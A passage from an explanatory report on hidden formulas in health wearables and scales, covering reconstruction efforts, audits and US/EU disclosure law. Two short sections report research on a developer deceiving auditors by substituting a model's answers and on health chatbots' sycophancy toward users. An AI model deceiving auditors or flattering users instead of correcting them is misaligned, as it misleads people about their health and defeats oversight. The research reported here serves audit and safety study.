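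Quick tests can also give wrong results. In *Body Analysing Scales*, a thread on the Quantified Self forum, a user describes a five-minute test of a Salter scale that produced terms for age and sex but left the coefficients of weight and H²/R unknown. The sex term subtracts 7.6 points of body water for men. Both published equations in the post add water for men, so the user may have the sign wrong.

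Researchers with a large dataset could skip the experiments and fit the equation by regression. *Establishing national normative values for adolescent body composition in Brazil* covers 59,000 adolescents and gives the general structure of the device's equation, but the coefficients are under a confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer. If the equation has that structure, the recorded inputs and results should be more than enough to estimate the coefficients, so the main obstacle is the agreement.

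### A hobbyist copy of Xiaomi's formula

Hobbyists have reconstructed a much longer calculation for Xiaomi's scales, so that owners can use the readings in other software. *Xiaomi Scale Body Metrics*, a program that prepares the readings for Garmin's website, begins with this equation:

lean mass = 9.058 × (height in metres)² + 0.32 × weight − 0.0068 × R − 0.0542 × age + 12.226

The program then subtracts 0.8 for men, 9.25 for women up to 49 and 7.25 for older women. In some weight ranges it also multiplies the result by a factor such as 0.96. One constant in the bone-mass formula is 0.245691014. Nobody could recover nine decimal places from a bathroom scale's display, so the hobbyists presumably found the constants in the company's software.

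The height and resistance terms are separate here, which would have misled the woman with the resistor. Take the 40-year-old man from earlier, who is 175 cm tall, weighs 80 kg and has a resistance of 500 ohms. If he assumed the H²/R form and changed only his height, he would calculate a b of 0.453, close to the 0.432 in the Hughes equation. He would then expect a 600-ohm resistor to lower his lean mass reading by 4.6 kg, but in the hobbyists' program it lowers it by 0.68 kg. He could find the mistake only by testing different resistors. Xiaomi is not the only company to use this form. *Body Fat and Body-Mass Index among a Multiethnic Sample* reports that an analyser made by Biodynamics also has separate terms for height squared and resistance, with constants the company keeps secret.

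The program estimates the man's body fat at 26.0 percent. A 10 percent higher resistance would raise the program's estimate by 0.4 points, compared with 3 points in the Hughes equation. Entering his sex as female would raise the program's estimate by 11 points.

The calculation also contains jumps that a few test readings would not reveal. A 30-year-old woman who is 158 cm tall with a resistance of 550 ohms gets a result of 34.3 percent fat at 60.0 kg but 37.0 percent at 60.1 kg, because a different factor applies above 60 kg. A 55 kg woman's calculated lean mass would rise by almost 2 kg on her 50th birthday. Any result above 63 percent fat appears as 75 percent.

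The code answers some questions about the other figures on the display. The visceral fat rating uses height, weight, age and sex but not the electrical measurement. For men, metabolic age is:

metabolic age = 54.2 − 0.7471 × height + 0.9161 × weight + 0.4184 × age + 0.0517 × R

The man's metabolic age is 39. It rises by less than half a year for each year he ages and by almost a year for each kilogram he gains.

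Outsiders can't be sure that Xiaomi's current app still uses these formulas. Comments in the program describe some of them as guesses. According to *mi scale exporter*, the guide to MiScale Exporter, another hobby app, the exact algorithm is unknown and results may differ slightly from the official ones. Bodymiscale, an add-on for home-automation software, dates the copied formulas to 2017 and offers alternatives based on published equations.

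Those alternatives have had faults of their own. In April 2026 Bodymiscale introduced a new lean-mass equation for foot-to-foot scales. According to the August release notes, the equation had no sex term and put women's lean mass about 16 percent too high, so their body fat was 12 to 15 percentage points too low. The software now multiplies women's lean mass by 0.84, which may leave it about 3 percent too low (1.16 × 0.84 ≈ 0.97). Users could read what had gone wrong and check the correction. However, one of the references for the correction was Xiaomi's own app, so the open formula partly depends on the closed one.

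### Why a watch is harder to copy

A watch allows some of the same experiments. A man could wear two watches of the same model on one walk, with his weight entered as 70 kg on one and 80 kg on the other. If they show 210 and 225 calories, each kilogram adds 1.5 calories, and the remaining 105 calories in each reading do not depend on the entered weight.

He can't change his pulse in the same way. If he walks faster to raise it, his arms also swing faster and he covers more ground, so he can't tell which input changed the result. Readiness scores also depend on past data. Polar compares each night with the previous 28, so testing the same bad night against two different baselines would take about two months, and the company might update the software in the meantime. The formula may also be non-linear. An hour of sleep might matter a great deal after a short night and not at all after a long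 one, and a trained model can contain many such interactions.

The usual approach is to approximate the score with a statistical model. A researcher exports several months of daily scores and the inputs the app displays, such as HRV, resting pulse and sleep duration, and adds averages over the previous week and month to stand in for the baseline. A regression then finds the weights that best predict the score. The researcher should fit the model on some of the days and test it on the rest, since a model with enough terms can reproduce almost any set of past scores.

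Even a very good imitation may have the wrong weights. Suppose the real and the imitation formulas are:

real score = 0.6 × HRV rating + 0.1 × pulse rating + 0.3 × sleep rating

imitation = 0.2 × HRV rating + 0.5 × pulse rating + 0.3 × sleep rating

HRV tends to be high on nights when the pulse is slow, so the ratings for HRV and pulse usually rise and fall together. When those two ratings are within 5 points of each other, the real and imitation scores differ by at most 2 points. But on a night with ratings of 40 for HRV, 80 for pulse and 70 for sleep, the real score is 53 and the imitation score is 69. The imitation therefore fails on an unusual night, when the owner is most likely to wonder about the score.

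Two real formulas from Tanita are almost as hard to tell apart. Kurtoğlu and colleagues used a device that calculates a male patient's body density as 1.100696 − 0.107903 × weight × Z/H² + 0.00017 × Z, where Z is impedance and H is height. *Positive Associations of Dietary Intake and Plasma Concentrations of Vitamin E* gives the formula for another Tanita model, with the constants 1.100455, 0.109766 and 0.000174. With the same conversion from density to fat, the 80 kg man has 23.2 percent body fat by the first formula and 23.5 percent by the second.

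An imitation can still show, for example, that sleep explains most of the variation in one person's score, but it can't show how much weight the company gives sleep.

### ActiGraph's activity counts

Scientists have also relied on instruments with hidden formulas. ActiGraph's motion sensors summarize movement in "counts". *Quantification of acceleration as activity counts in ActiGraph wearable* (Neishabouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 20,000 papers had used the company's devices by the end of 2021. ActiGraph had published the method its earliest models used to calculate counts, but not the details for later models.

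Unlike smartwatch owners, researchers using ActiGraph's devices could compare the raw signal with the counts that the company's software made from it, because from 2010 the devices supplied several days of raw data. Brønd and colleagues used such comparisons to build an approximation of ActiGraph's algorithm, which they applied to data from another maker's monitor. In everyday life, its average count differed from ActiGraph's by only 2.2 percent. But for individual 10-second periods, the limits of agreement ranged from about −49 to 41 counts in one participant to −156 to 140 in another, and the errors grew as people moved more vigorously.

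In 2022 ActiGraph published the algorithm and free code for it. Neishabouri and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company, describe these main steps:

1. Convert the signal to 30 readings a second, and filter out movement much slower than 0.2 or faster than 2 cycles a second.
2. Multiply by about 17.1 and ignore minus signs.
3. Round down, replacing anything below 4 with 0 and anything above 128 with 128.
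4. Average every three readings, round down again and add up the results over the chosen period.

Multiplication turns filtered values of 0.2, 0.5 and 10 into 3.4, 8.6 and 171, which then become 0, 8 and 128. Their average rounds down to 45. The published code gave exactly the same counts as ActiGraph's own software on simulated data.

The outside version used a 20th-order filter, but the real one turned out to be 7th-order, which uses far fewer past readings. Despite this difference, the approximation was close enough for experiments on the method. In *Effects of Frequency Filtering on Intensity and Noise*, researchers replaced the reconstructed filter with wider ones to see how much movement the original removed.

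The filter matters because running produces fast vibrations. *A Biomechanical Re-Examination of Physical Activity Measurement with Accelerometers* cites research in which counts peaked at about 10 km/h, although acceleration kept rising at higher speeds. Children also produce fewer counts than adults at the same speed. Researchers using ENMO, an open measure that subtracts 1 g for gravity from total acceleration, have found higher values in children than in adults. So the choice of formula can reverse a comparison between age groups.

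Publication made it possible to build exact copies. *Algorithm Validation for Quantifying ActiGraph™ Physical Activity Metrics* implements the published steps in MATLAB for a study of people with chronic back pain. But the steps became available after two decades of research, and only because the company decided to publish them.

### An open-source watch

Researchers can avoid reconstruction by recording raw data and applying open algorithms, as Wei and colleagues did for people with obesity. They can also buy a watch with open software. *Validation of an Open-Source Smartwatch for Continuous Monitoring of Physical Activity* (Ravanelli, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025) tested the Bangle.js2, which stores its data on the watch instead of sending them to a company.

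Twenty-three people wore the Bangle alongside a Fitbit Charge 5 on a treadmill while an investigator counted their steps. At 2 mph, the mean percentage error was 56 percent for the Bangle and 6 percent for the Fitbit. At 5 mph, the errors were 6 and 3 percent. According to the abstract, the Bangle became acceptable at 5 km/h, a normal walking pace, but the results show that the speed was 5 mph, or 8 km/h.

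Over 24 hours of ordinary life, the Bangle counted an average of 531 fewer steps than the Fitbit. Because the Bangle's code is open, the researchers could look for the cause. Its software waits for at least six steps within a certain time before it registers any, which probably explains many of the missing steps. They could not find out why the Fitbit did better, because its software is closed.

Even in this watch, the Bangle, the heart-rate algorithm is a black box. The open version agreed so poorly with a chest strap in pilot tests that a firmware update replaced it with a proprietary one from Vcare, the Chinese maker of the light sensor. The update came out during the study, so the researchers recruited more people to test it. In 26 people, the mean error was 9.3 percent for the Bangle and 6.9 percent for the Fitbit, rising to 13.2 and 9.7 percent during movement. None of the 26 reported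 a skin type above III.

An open watch therefore suits a long study that needs the same method throughout, especially if the participants walk at a normal pace or faster. A buyer who only wants an accurate step count is better off with the Fitbit.

### How much access does an audit need?

Researchers who audit decision-making software face the same choice between testing from outside and asking for access. Their studies mostly concern loans, benefits or criminal justice, but the statistical principles apply to health devices too.

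In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when auditors do not know who a platform's customers are. They trained a model on Californian data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and measured the gap between how often it predicted a high income for men and for women. The true gap in California was 0.01. When they queried the model with people from other states, the estimate was off by about 0.13 on average, even though the model's answers had not been manipulated.

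The same thing could happen with a watch. Suppose its calorie error is 10 percent for lean people and 30 percent for people with obesity, regardless of sex. If 40 percent of the company's customers of each sex have obesity, the average error is 18 percent for both women and men. But if 60 percent of the women a researcher recruits have obesity and only 20 percent of the men do, the average error in the study is 22 percent for women and 14 percent for men, a gap that doesn't exist among the customers. The researcher could avoid this mistake by comparing women and men of the same build, but only after realizing that build matters.

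Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the platform run its model on its own customers' data and release a version that protects their privacy, either by adding random noise or by generating artificial records with the same statistical patterns. An auditor can correct for noise whose strength is known, but the correction is exact only with an unlimited number of records. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage, and found that anonymizing or trimming individual records can greatly increase the auditor's error. Small groups are the most exposed to this error, and they are often the reason for the audit. The proposal also relies on the platform to run its real model honestly.

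*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) measured how much auditors gain from seeing inside a model, asking it more questions and using more computing power. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps between two groups, and a separate program to estimate each gap. Asking more questions reduced the error in these estimates by 0.04 to 0.10 when the estimating program was reasonably large, and using a larger program reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

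Access mattered more when the auditor had to detect cheating. In a second test, the developer sometimes answered a question with the model's response to a different one. An auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than chance at detecting this, but detection improved as the auditor saw more of the model's internal calculations. If a watch company offered to run its software on researchers' recordings and return the results, the researchers would have similar difficulty checking that it had used the right recordings.

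These were artificial models with five inputs, so the numbers do not carry over to watches, but the general result fits the evidence on wearables well. A team that wants to know how much worse a watch performs for people with obesity should spend its money on recruiting more of them. Goyal and colleagues did not test how well an auditor can explain a gap, which is what the Miami researchers could not do without the software.

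### Health chatbots

Many people also use chatbots for health advice, and these are harder to test than watches because outsiders do not even know the inputs. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) investigated whether chatbots give different health advice to different users. They invented users who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, and adapted questionnaires about vaccination and reproductive health into conversations. They looked particularly for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users instead of correcting them.

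They describe five barriers:

- Simple factual questions got stable answers, which could hide sycophancy that appears only after the user has pushed back several times.
- The companies do not disclose whether location, cookies, account history or earlier conversations influence an answer, and testers cannot always reset a session to a clean state.
- Terms of service, rate limits and software that blocks automated visitors prevent large tests through the ordinary website. Programmers' interfaces are easier to use but may behave differently.
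- An answer can be accurate and still reassure someone too much. Human reviewers are hard to standardize, and a chatbot used as a judge may favour the same agreeable style.
- The products change without a version number that researchers could cite.

Researchers who study watches will recognize the last of these. The second is worse than anything in the scale example, where the tester could at least write down the inputs. If two invented users get different advice about chest pain, the cause might be their stated beliefs, the account's history or chance. Repeating each conversation many times would help to rule out chance, but the rate limits make this difficult.

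Gorijavolu and colleagues want companies to disclose which kinds of user information affect health answers, without having to reveal the algorithm. They also ask for version identifiers, legal protection for researchers who test the public product, and continued monitoring after release. Their paper describes one team's difficulties and does not report how often the advice differed, so it supports the case for access better than it supports any conclusion about the chatbots' safety.

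### A recovered formula without its population

A researcher who had a watch's complete calorie formula could calculate its error for any group with suitable laboratory data, without buying a watch. But the researcher could not tell from the formula whom the company had measured to produce it.

A formula does not reveal whose data it was based on, because different groups can produce the same one. In the example of the four lean cyclists, the company's formula, weight × (pulse − 60)/750, in effect treats everyone as 20 percent fat. Data from four cyclists with exactly 20 percent fat would produce it, but so would data from 1,000 people, half with 10 percent fat and half with 30 percent, provided that both halves had the same weights and pulses. The larger group would have given the company evidence that its formula reads too low for lean people and too high for fatter ones, while the four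 cyclists would have given it no evidence about anyone else.

Published regressions come with a description of the volunteers, but anyone who recovers a formula from outside has to get that information from the company. The constants in Tanita's equation for women have six or seven digits, and nobody can tell from them whether the company measured 50 women or 50,000.

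## Does the law require manufacturers to disclose how their algorithms work?

Since only the company can say whom it measured, it matters whether anyone can make it answer. As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union obliges a manufacturer to publish the formula behind a wellness figure. Some laws do give owners and researchers other things:

| Law | Formula | Calibration population | Raw data |
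|---|---|---|---|
| US policy on wellness products | No | No | No |
| US clearance of medical devices | No | In outline | No |
| EU medical device rules | No | Not for most watch features | No |
| EU Data Act | No | No | Yes, if the maker can readily obtain it |
| EU data-protection law | At most a general explanation | No | Yes, if the maker keeps it |
| EU AI Act | No | Perhaps, from August 2027 at the earliest | No |

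### Wellness products and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which by law include products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Because the definition depends on intended use, a product can be a medical device while another with the same sensor and formula is not. A watch that displays the message "your pulse was higher than usual, so take it easy today" is probably a wellness product, but it would be a medical device if it used the same reading to warn of a heart-rhythm disorder.

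According to *Bridging the Regulatory Divide*, by Kelshiker, Cheng and colleagues (2025), this test of "objective intent" depends on how a company labels and markets its product, regardless of how customers use it. On this reading, a company can avoid FDA oversight by not making medical claims. This is mostly right, but the regulation also lets FDA infer intent from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale.

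The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) describes two reasons that many wellness products are not held to device rules. In 2016 Congress removed software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" from the definition of a device, if it is unrelated to disease. For other low-risk wellness products, including hardware, FDA uses enforcement discretion, meaning it does not enforce the device rules even if they apply. FDA can change this enforcement policy on its own, but only Congress can change the definition.

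On either route, the maker does not have to seek permission before selling the product or report injuries to FDA afterwards. A calorie count, body-fat percentage or readiness score can therefore reach customers without any official seeing the formula.

### The January 2026 guidance

FDA issued its current guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), on 6 January. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the previous version, from 2019, did not address products that estimate bodily values such as blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose and HRV. The new version allows them as wellness products if they are non-invasive and low-risk, do not guide medical treatment or replace an authorized device, and do not show values that mimic clinical ones unless the maker has validated them.

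Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that FDA had taken the opposite position on blood pressure only six months earlier. The policy still excludes skin-piercing sensors, even if the maker sells them only to people curious about how their bodies respond to food.

FDA uses the word "validated" much more loosely than a research paper would. At FDA's *Town Hall* (2026) on 11 February, the agency's Aneesh Deoras was asked what the word means and whether the evidence has to be public. FDA accepts a manufacturer's own tests, sets "no specific requirements for validation", and encourages but does not require publication. If a company publishes nothing, the agency may ask for a summary.

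*When Does a Fitness Tracker Become a Medical Device?* (Martinez, 2026) reports on a commentary by the Duke engineer Jessilyn Dunn and colleagues, who object that the guidance sets no minimum for study design, sample size, diversity of participants, independent testing or public reporting. A company could compare its blood pressure estimates with cuff readings from 20 lean students, find an average error of zero and call the values validated. FDA might disagree if it saw the study, but the guidance sets no numerical threshold that the study would fail to meet.

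The policy even restricts some of what manufacturers can tell owners. A resting pulse of 100 beats per minute is the accepted threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. A wellness watch may use that threshold to trigger a notification, but FDA does not want the message to include the number or name the condition. The manufacturer may tell the owner only that the pulse was high and that a doctor might help. The message may include a number if the threshold comes from the owner's typical values.

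US law exempts some programs that recommend a diagnosis or treatment to doctors from device rules, but only if the doctor can independently review the basis for the recommendation. A black box is therefore more likely to need the FDA's permission. Congress did not attach this condition to the exemption for consumer lifestyle software.

### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP introduced Blood Pressure Insights in 2025. The owner calibrates it once with an ordinary cuff, and each morning the band estimates blood pressure from heart rate, HRV and blood-flow patterns during sleep. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, WHOOP trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members.

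In its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, FDA told WHOOP that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorized medical device. WHOOP had argued that the feature was lifestyle software. FDA replied that an estimate of blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company writes on its website. It also cited the green, yellow and orange gauge that displayed the reading and WHOOP's advertising of "medical-grade" insights. In FDA's view, disclaimers could not outweigh all this, and it had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their high blood pressure.

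FDA also argued in the letter that even a pure wellness product of this kind would not be low-risk. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so a person with a falsely low reading may feel safe and go untreated. A doctor who then measures a high value may attribute it to nerves.

Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August that WHOOP had kept the feature running. FDA then abandoned its position in the January guidance. One of the guidance's new examples is a wrist-worn product that displays sleep, pulse and blood pressure, which closely resembles WHOOP's band. RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices* quotes the conclusion that such a product qualifies as a general wellness device "provided the product has validated values for blood pressure".

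FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) ended the dispute on 17 June. FDA wrote that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against the feature "as modified", and limited the decision to that version. The decision is not a clearance, and FDA did not vouch for the readings.

The modifications appear to have been small. WHOOP told MedTech Dive that it had adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that nobody would think the feature was classifying blood pressure clinically. A spokesperson calls the changes "purely visual" in Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. If so, the algorithm did not change, and it went from unlawful to tolerated because of a new policy and a redrawn dial.

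That outcome is consistent with a legal test based on intended use, since colours and labels affect how people understand a number. But it leaves the argument about risk unanswered, because redrawing the dial doesn't correct a falsely low reading. WHOOP says that it validated the estimates against clinical readings and that FDA never questioned their accuracy. In its letter, FDA discusses the danger of inaccurate readings in general but cites no test of WHOOP's. Neither letter contains an error figure or describes the people on whom WHOOP trained the model.

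### What a clearance makes public

Apple instead obtained FDA clearance for its hypertension feature on 11 September 2025. The feature notifies users who may have hypertension but does not display a blood pressure reading.

Most cleared watch features go through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Apple's comparison product was hospital software that looks for a thickened heart muscle in an ECG. The two products differ in disease, sensor and user, so their equivalence is weak evidence that their algorithms are similar. The company must also supply a summary for the public. *Content and format of a 510(k) summary*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires enough detail to explain the basis for the decision.

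The summary in FDA (2025) is 12 pages long. Apple enrolled 2,229 people without a diagnosis of hypertension, gave them a home blood pressure monitor as the reference method, and analysed the 1,863 who provided enough data. The watch notified 41.2 percent of those with hypertension (its sensitivity) and correctly gave no notification to 92.3 percent of those without it (its specificity).

Anyone can use these two figures to work out how likely a notification is to be right. In the study, 31.4 percent of people had hypertension. Among 1,000 users with the same rate, the watch would correctly notify 129 of the 314 people with hypertension and wrongly notify 53 of the other 686. So 71 percent of notifications would be right, and 185 people with hypertension would not be notified. If only 10 percent of users had undiagnosed hypertension, the watch would correctly notify 41 people and wrongly notify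 69, so 37 percent of notifications would be right.

The summary also reports a two-year study of repeated use over six separate 30-day periods. Specificity was 86.4 percent, so about 14 percent of people without hypertension got at least one false notification. If each period carried an independent 7.7 percent chance of error, the share would be about 38 percent. The false notifications must therefore be concentrated in certain people, which fits the finding that most came in the first month.

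Apple's summary compares groups using ratios adjusted for differences in age, sex, build, race and blood pressure. People under 60 were 0.69 times as likely as older people to get a correct notification, and people with a BMI of 30 or less were 0.67 times as likely as heavier people. Apple calls this clinically acceptable because the older and heavier groups are at higher risk.

Apple states its conclusions about race and skin tone more firmly than its data support. The sensitivity ratio for lighter skin compared with the two darkest types was 1.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.47. The data are compatible with no difference, and also with a sensitivity almost 50 percent higher on lighter skin. The summary describes adjusted performance in Asian participants as "on par" with that in others, but the adjusted ratio in its table is 1.42 in favour of non-Asian participants,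 with an interval from 0.86 to 2.35. Readers can challenge these conclusions only because the summary includes the intervals, and WHOOP's customers have nothing comparable to examine.

The summary gives only the size of the calibration population. Apple trained one part of the model on unlabelled signals from over 86,000 people, and another on signals and cuff readings from over 9,800. The summary describes these people as diverse, but the demographic breakdown comes from a paper Apple published voluntarily. In the training set, for example, 54 percent were women, 23 percent were 60 or older, and 13 percent had skin in the two darkest categories.

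The voluntary paper also shows that people with the two darkest skin types made up 15.1 percent of those enrolled in the validation study but 12.2 percent of those analysed. That implies the study lost about a third of them and about a seventh of everyone else. The cause could be weak light signals, too few cuff readings or breaches of the study rules, but Apple does not break these down by skin type. The table also has at least one mistake. It gives women as 43.1 percent (961) of the 2,229 people enrolled and 54.5 percent (1,015) of the 1,863 analysed, but a study can't analyse more women than it enrolled.

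Regulators in different countries release different details about the same feature. The US summary states that the results beat goals set in advance but does not give those goals. The report by Japan's regulator, PMDA, lists them as 30 percent for sensitivity, which the watch exceeded easily, and 90 percent for specificity, which it exceeded narrowly.

The formula stays secret even after clearance. The summary describes a deep-learning model, a linear model on top of it, and a step that combines the scores, but gives no weights and no threshold for a notification. Requesting FDA's files would probably not help. The eCFR's *Policy on disclosure of Food and Drug Administration records* commits the agency to releasing as much as it can while respecting trade secrets. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Trade secrets and commercial or financial information which is privileged or confidential* (2012)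 defines trade secrets to include any commercially valuable formula used in making or processing goods. Under the same rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), trade secrets that a company submits to FDA are "not available for public disclosure".

Clearance does help with silent updates. FDA approved a plan that lets Apple retrain the model, add demographic inputs or change the notification rule without a new application. In return, Apple has to show that each new version performs no worse than the first release, if necessary by having people wear two watches at once. It must also update the instructions for use to describe the change, the data behind it and the tests. Owners whose exercise minutes jumped after a watchOS update had no right to such testing or disclosure.

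### European medical device rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, makes a similar distinction. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, predicting or monitoring disease, and the preamble excludes software for "life-style and well-being purposes". The intended purpose is the use the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions and advertising, and in its clinical evaluation.

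Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. That body sees the technical documentation, but the public does not. The regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for class III, the highest risk class. A watch feature in class IIa doesn't need one, so a buyer can learn less about it from official European sources than from the US summary.

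The regulation requires the maker of a medical device with a measuring function to state the limits of the device's accuracy, which is more than the US wellness policy requires for a blood pressure estimate. But this requirement does not apply to a readiness score or to an ordinary body-fat scale sold for fitness, and makers can meet it without disclosing the formula or the calibration population.

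### The Data Act and the right to raw data

The law most useful to researchers in Europe is the Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, which covers connected products in general, including health and lifestyle equipment. Since 12 September 2025, owners have been able to request the data their product generates, free of charge and in a machine-readable format, along with the information needed to interpret them. They can also have the company send the data to someone else, such as a university. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must be designed to give the owner direct access to the data where feasible.

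According to the preamble, the right covers raw and lightly processed data but not information that a company infers with "proprietary, complex algorithms". On a body-fat scale, it should therefore cover the resistance reading but not the fat percentage. That is close to what the expert groups on bioimpedance have asked for.

The right covers only data that the company can obtain without disproportionate effort. If the scale sends the resistance to a phone app or server, the owner has a good claim to it. But there may be nothing to hand over if the scale calculates the fat percentage itself and discards the resistance. A watch may also discard its light signal, because keeping it takes a lot of storage and battery power.

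The smallest companies are also largely exempt, which matters for apps and start-ups. A company can insist on confidentiality measures to protect trade secrets, and in exceptional cases can refuse a request if it shows that disclosure would very likely cause serious economic damage. Owners may not use the data to develop a competing product or to learn about the maker's "production methods". A company might argue that the latter restriction covers reconstructing its formula from raw data. Checking the accuracy of the output seems safer because it is a different purpose.

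### Explanations under data-protection law and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The copy should include scores and any raw sensor signals the company has kept. The right does not cover data that stay on the owner's device.

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but this applies mainly to decisions that a company makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A readiness score of 47, accompanied by advice to rest for a day, has no such effect. The right would more likely apply if an insurer automatically raised premiums for people with low scores.

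Even then, the person would not get the equation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case (C-203/22) in which a phone company had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone would not count as one. When a company claims a trade secret, a court or data-protection authority has to see the information and weigh the company's interests against the person's. For a health score, an adequate explanation might cover which readings mattered most and how a different HRV would have changed the result, but it would not describe the calibration population.

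The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, comes closest to addressing the population on which an algorithm was developed. Medical software that uses AI and needs an independent assessment counts as high-risk. Its makers must use training and test data that represent the intended users well enough, and must document those data for the authorities. The instructions must include, where appropriate, the software's performance in specific groups and relevant information about the training data.

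These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year. The Act also requires instructions for "deployers", a term that excludes people who use a system privately, so a hospital would have a stronger claim to them than the owner of a watch. Wellness scores generally fall outside the high-risk category, and a fixed equation like Tanita's may not count as AI.

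### May researchers take the algorithm apart?

When no law makes a company disclose its formula, researchers can try to reconstruct it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of learning a secret, and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows people to observe, study, disassemble and test a product they lawfully possess. Trade secret law therefore doesn't prevent someone from testing her own scale by holding a dumbbell or entering a false height, though other legal restrictions may apply.

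Contracts can take this freedom away. Many terms of service forbid reverse engineering, and US courts have enforced such clauses. The researchers in Brazil who know their analyser's coefficients under a confidentiality agreement can't simply publish them, though someone who worked them out from a purchased device might be free to. European law gives users more protection. Under the Software Directive, a licensed user may observe, study and test a program during normal use, and a contract term that forbids this is void. Decompiling the code, which means translating it back into readable form, is lawful only for limited purposes, such as making another program work with it or correcting errors.

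In the US, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a digital lock on a copyrighted work, including the code in a watch. A researcher who breaks encryption to read a formula in that code may violate the law, even though copyright does not protect the formula itself. Experiments that only vary the inputs do not require bypassing a lock.

The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and the current ones date from October 2024. Two come close to what a health researcher needs:

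- Good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices is exempt, but only for finding or fixing security flaws. A calorie formula that reads too high for people with obesity is not a security flaw.
- Patients, or people acting for them, may bypass locks to reach data from their own medical devices and monitoring systems. This covers data and not the algorithm, and it is unclear whether it covers a watch that its maker insists is not a medical device.

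In the same round, the Librarian refused an exemption for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI, reasoning that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their platforms and accounts, not from the ban on breaking digital locks. Teams that test health chatbots have the same difficulty. A US federal court ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that breaking a website's terms to study discrimination is not a crime under the main anti-hacking law. But the company can still close the researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

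None of these exemptions helps with a formula that runs only on the company's server. Taking apart the watch or its app would not reveal the formula, and breaking into the server would be a crime in both the United States and Europe.

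## Is there a good case for keeping the algorithm secret?

The law mostly lets companies decide what to publish about a wellness figure, and they have some serious reasons for publishing little. Those reasons justify withholding some details much better than others.

### Copying costly work

A company may spend years developing a formula that a rival could copy in minutes. Suppose a company pays for 2,000 nights in a sleep laboratory, at $1,500 each, to train an algorithm that recognizes sleep stages. That comes to $3 million, or $10 for each of the 300,000 smart rings it sells. A rival with a copy of the trained model could skip the laboratory and charge $10 less. If companies expected this, fewer would pay for the laboratory nights.

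Oura's chief executive, Tom Hale, says in the March 2024 press release *ŌURA Files ITC Action Against Ultrahuman, RingConn and Circular for Patent Infringement* that the company has spent "over a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars" developing its smart ring. The sum covers hardware as well as algorithms.

The usual alternative to secrecy is a patent, which requires the inventor to publish the invention but lets them stop others from using it for a limited time. Oura had more than 1,140 patents and applications by June 2026, according to the5krunner's *Oura IPO* (2026). In September 2025 the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports, ruled for Oura against Ultrahuman and RingConn. But patents are expensive to enforce. The Next Web's *Oura’s $924m loss is the price of buying back its own shares* reports that professional fees, mostly for patent and similar litigation,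 added $48.3 million to Oura's costs in one reporting period. US law also does not allow a patent on a mathematical formula as such, so a patent might protect the sensor but not the formula's constants.

The argument is therefore strong for a trained model but much weaker for a body-fat scale with four constants. A competitor can buy the scale and recover the constants with a resistor and a dumbbell, and trade secret law allows this. Keeping such a short formula secret probably hinders a dietitian more than a rival manufacturer. The legal scholar Nicholson Price (2017) adds in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* that a head start and a large user base can protect a software company even after others have worked out its code.

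A description of the data gives away even less, because a rival who learned the ages and skin tones of Oura's customers would still not have any of their readings. Oura filed in September 2026 to sell shares to the public, and SiliconANGLE reports that the filing describes 42 billion hours of readings. According to SGI Europe, these readings train models that become harder to replicate the longer customers stay.

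Oura has published a good deal about its sleep algorithm. Its lead sleep algorithm scientist writes in *Sleep Staging Is Not Guesswork* (2026) that a 2021 journal article covered the model, the training data and how much each sensor contributes to accuracy. Oura's revenue more than doubled in fiscal 2025, to $907.9 million, so this degree of openness evidently did not do the company serious harm.

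At least one project, Open Wearables, publishes every coefficient, threshold and weighting of its sleep and resilience scores, according to Maksymowicz in *Why does your recovery score say 58% today?*, and users can change them to suit endurance athletes or older people. But Open Wearables is software, so it does not have to recover the cost of developing a ring. Publishing the weights also doesn't prove that the resilience score measures resilience.

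### What would a model's weights explain?

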